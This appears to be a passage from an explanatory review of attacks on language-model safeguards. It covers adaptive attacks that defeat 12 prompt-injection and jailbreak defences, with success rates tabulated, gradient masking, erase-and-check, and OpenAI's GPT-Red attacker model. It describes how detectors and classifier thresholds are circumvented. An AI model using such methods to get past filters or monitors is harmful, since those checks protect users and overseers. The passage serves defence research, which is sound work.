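Suppose two layers usually give similar readings, with a correlation of 0.9. A prompt that puts both readings one standard deviation above average has a distance of about 1.0. If one reading is one standard deviation above average and the other is one below, the distance is about 4.5, because the two readings rarely differ that much, even though neither is unusual by itself.

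The median distance was 2.7 for prompts without a string, whether harmless or harmful, and 7.1 for prompts with a string designed to evade JBShield. Given one such attack and one ordinary prompt, the new detector would give the attack the higher score 99% of the time. Derya and Sunar also designed an attack on their own detector, using full knowledge of how it works. It succeeded only 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation. This is a stricter test than most defences get, but other researchers may still find better attacks. Derya and Sunar cite earlier work that defeated detectors using the same kind of distance on raw activations.

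### Twelve defences against adaptive attacks

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences with attacks tailored to each one, using gradients, reinforcement learning, automated search and human testers. In the reinforcement learning attack, a language model proposed prompts and learned from the score each one received. In the automated search, a language model repeatedly revised the most promising attempts, but its weights did not change. Both methods mostly produced readable text.

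| Defence | How it works | Automated attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text | Search | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Search | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective prompt | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective prompt | Gradients (GCG) | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Disrupts harmful activations | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
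| StruQ | Trains the model against injections | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model against injections | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Detect injections with a separate classifier | Search | Above 90% each |
| PIGuard | Detects injections with a separate classifier | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether the input stops a model from repeating a secret | Reinforcement learning | Bypassed in every case |
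| MELON | Runs an agent twice and compares its actions | Search | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

Most of these defences had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. For example, a fixed set of injections succeeded against Meta-SecAlign only 2% of the time, compared with 96% for the search. Token searches designed by coding agents later succeeded against it too. The results for MELON show most clearly how much knowledge of a defence helps an attacker, since the same kind of search succeeded 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% with it.

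The percentages come from different benchmarks and targets, so they can't be used to rank the defences. They also reflect persistent attackers. The reinforcement learning attack ran 32 sessions of five attempts for each case, and the search against the classifiers had access to their confidence scores. A casual attacker would do worse, and Nasr and colleagues still consider such classifiers useful for blocking simple attacks.

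Nasr and colleagues used GCG only against RPO, a defence that also uses gradients to optimise a protective prompt. GCG did almost as well there as reinforcement learning, so the study doesn't show that gradient attacks would fail against the other 11 defences. The researchers chose other methods because they consider current gradient attacks unreliable, and they recommend working directly with text. However, token searches did best in the comparison by Boreiko and colleagues, possibly because the language model attackers there had no training on the targets.

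Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 participants defeated all 40 challenges. On a selected subset, the participants succeeded in 100% of cases, compared with 69% for the search. The 100% combines the efforts of many people, so it doesn't show that a typical participant could outperform the search.

### Robustness or misleading gradients?

GCG can fail against a model either because no suitable string exists or because the gradient doesn't lead to one. Only in the first case is the model actually robust. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described the second problem for image classifiers in 2018, when they defeated several defences that had seemed strong because they hid useful gradients.

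For example, suppose a filter blocks any prompt with a risk score above 0.5. Reducing a prompt's score from 0.80 to 0.79 doesn't change the decision, so the gradient of the decision is zero. But the underlying score still changes smoothly, and a search can follow its gradient until the prompt falls below the threshold and gets through.

Random changes to the input create a different problem by making the gradient vary from one copy to the next. Averaging over many copies can reduce this noise. Reasoning models are difficult to attack because the answer depends on text the model has yet to write. Even when nobody has tried to hide the gradient, it may contain too little information. In the tests of Qwen3-4B as an agent, choosing replacement tokens at random worked at least as well as using gradients.

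Testing a defence with a method that needs no gradients can help tell these cases apart. If random search, reinforcement learning or a person succeeds where GCG fails, the model is not robust. Circuit breakers failed this test when reinforcement learning found text that worked on every HarmBench request tested. JBShield had a different weakness. Its gradients remained useful, but the standard objective didn't penalise prompts that the detector would flag.

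A few defences offer proofs that no added string can succeed, under strict limits. One of them, erase-and-check, runs a safety filter on a prompt and shortened versions of it, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If the attacker may add up to 20 tokens at the end, the filter needs to check only 21 versions, one of which is the original request without the suffix. A suffix within that limit therefore cannot hide a request that the filter would flag without the suffix.

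The proof gives no protection when the filter misses the original request, or when the attacker rewrites the request instead of adding to it. The method also becomes impractical if the extra tokens can go anywhere, because there are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to remove 20 tokens from a prompt of 100. It may block more harmless prompts too, since each shortened version is another chance for a false alarm.

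### Language models as attackers

OpenAI's GPT-Red, described in July 2026, is a language model trained to find prompt injections. It started from GPT-5.5 and learned by attacking a varied group of other models that were learning to resist. OpenAI rewarded GPT-Red for successful attacks, and the other models for resisting them and finishing their original tasks. The training used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model.

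GPT-Red needs no gradients from its target. It writes an attack, tries it on the target, reads the result and revises the text. Against GPT-5.1, in scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection contest, it succeeded more often than the human contestants had. GPT-5.5 without GPT-Red's training roughly matched the contestants when it wrote a single attack, and did better when it could query the target. Wallace and colleagues caution that humans may think of kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider.

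OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In the contest scenarios, GPT-Red's average success rate against the new model was below 4%. The new model resisted 95.9% of attacks that imitate a model's own reasoning, while GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2%. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the human attacks from the contest, after the researchers corrected one grading error. On the strongest attacks, datasets and types of task that OpenAI had kept out of training, its resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89%, although some of these tests contained errors that made a perfect score impossible.

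The rate below 4% was measured with the same attacker that helped train the model, so GPT-5.6 had already learned from many similar attacks. The human attacks were a fixed set written against earlier models, the kind of test Nasr and colleagues warn against. Because these evaluations used attacks written by people and language models, their results can't predict how GPT-5.6 would respond to a gradient search run on its own weights.
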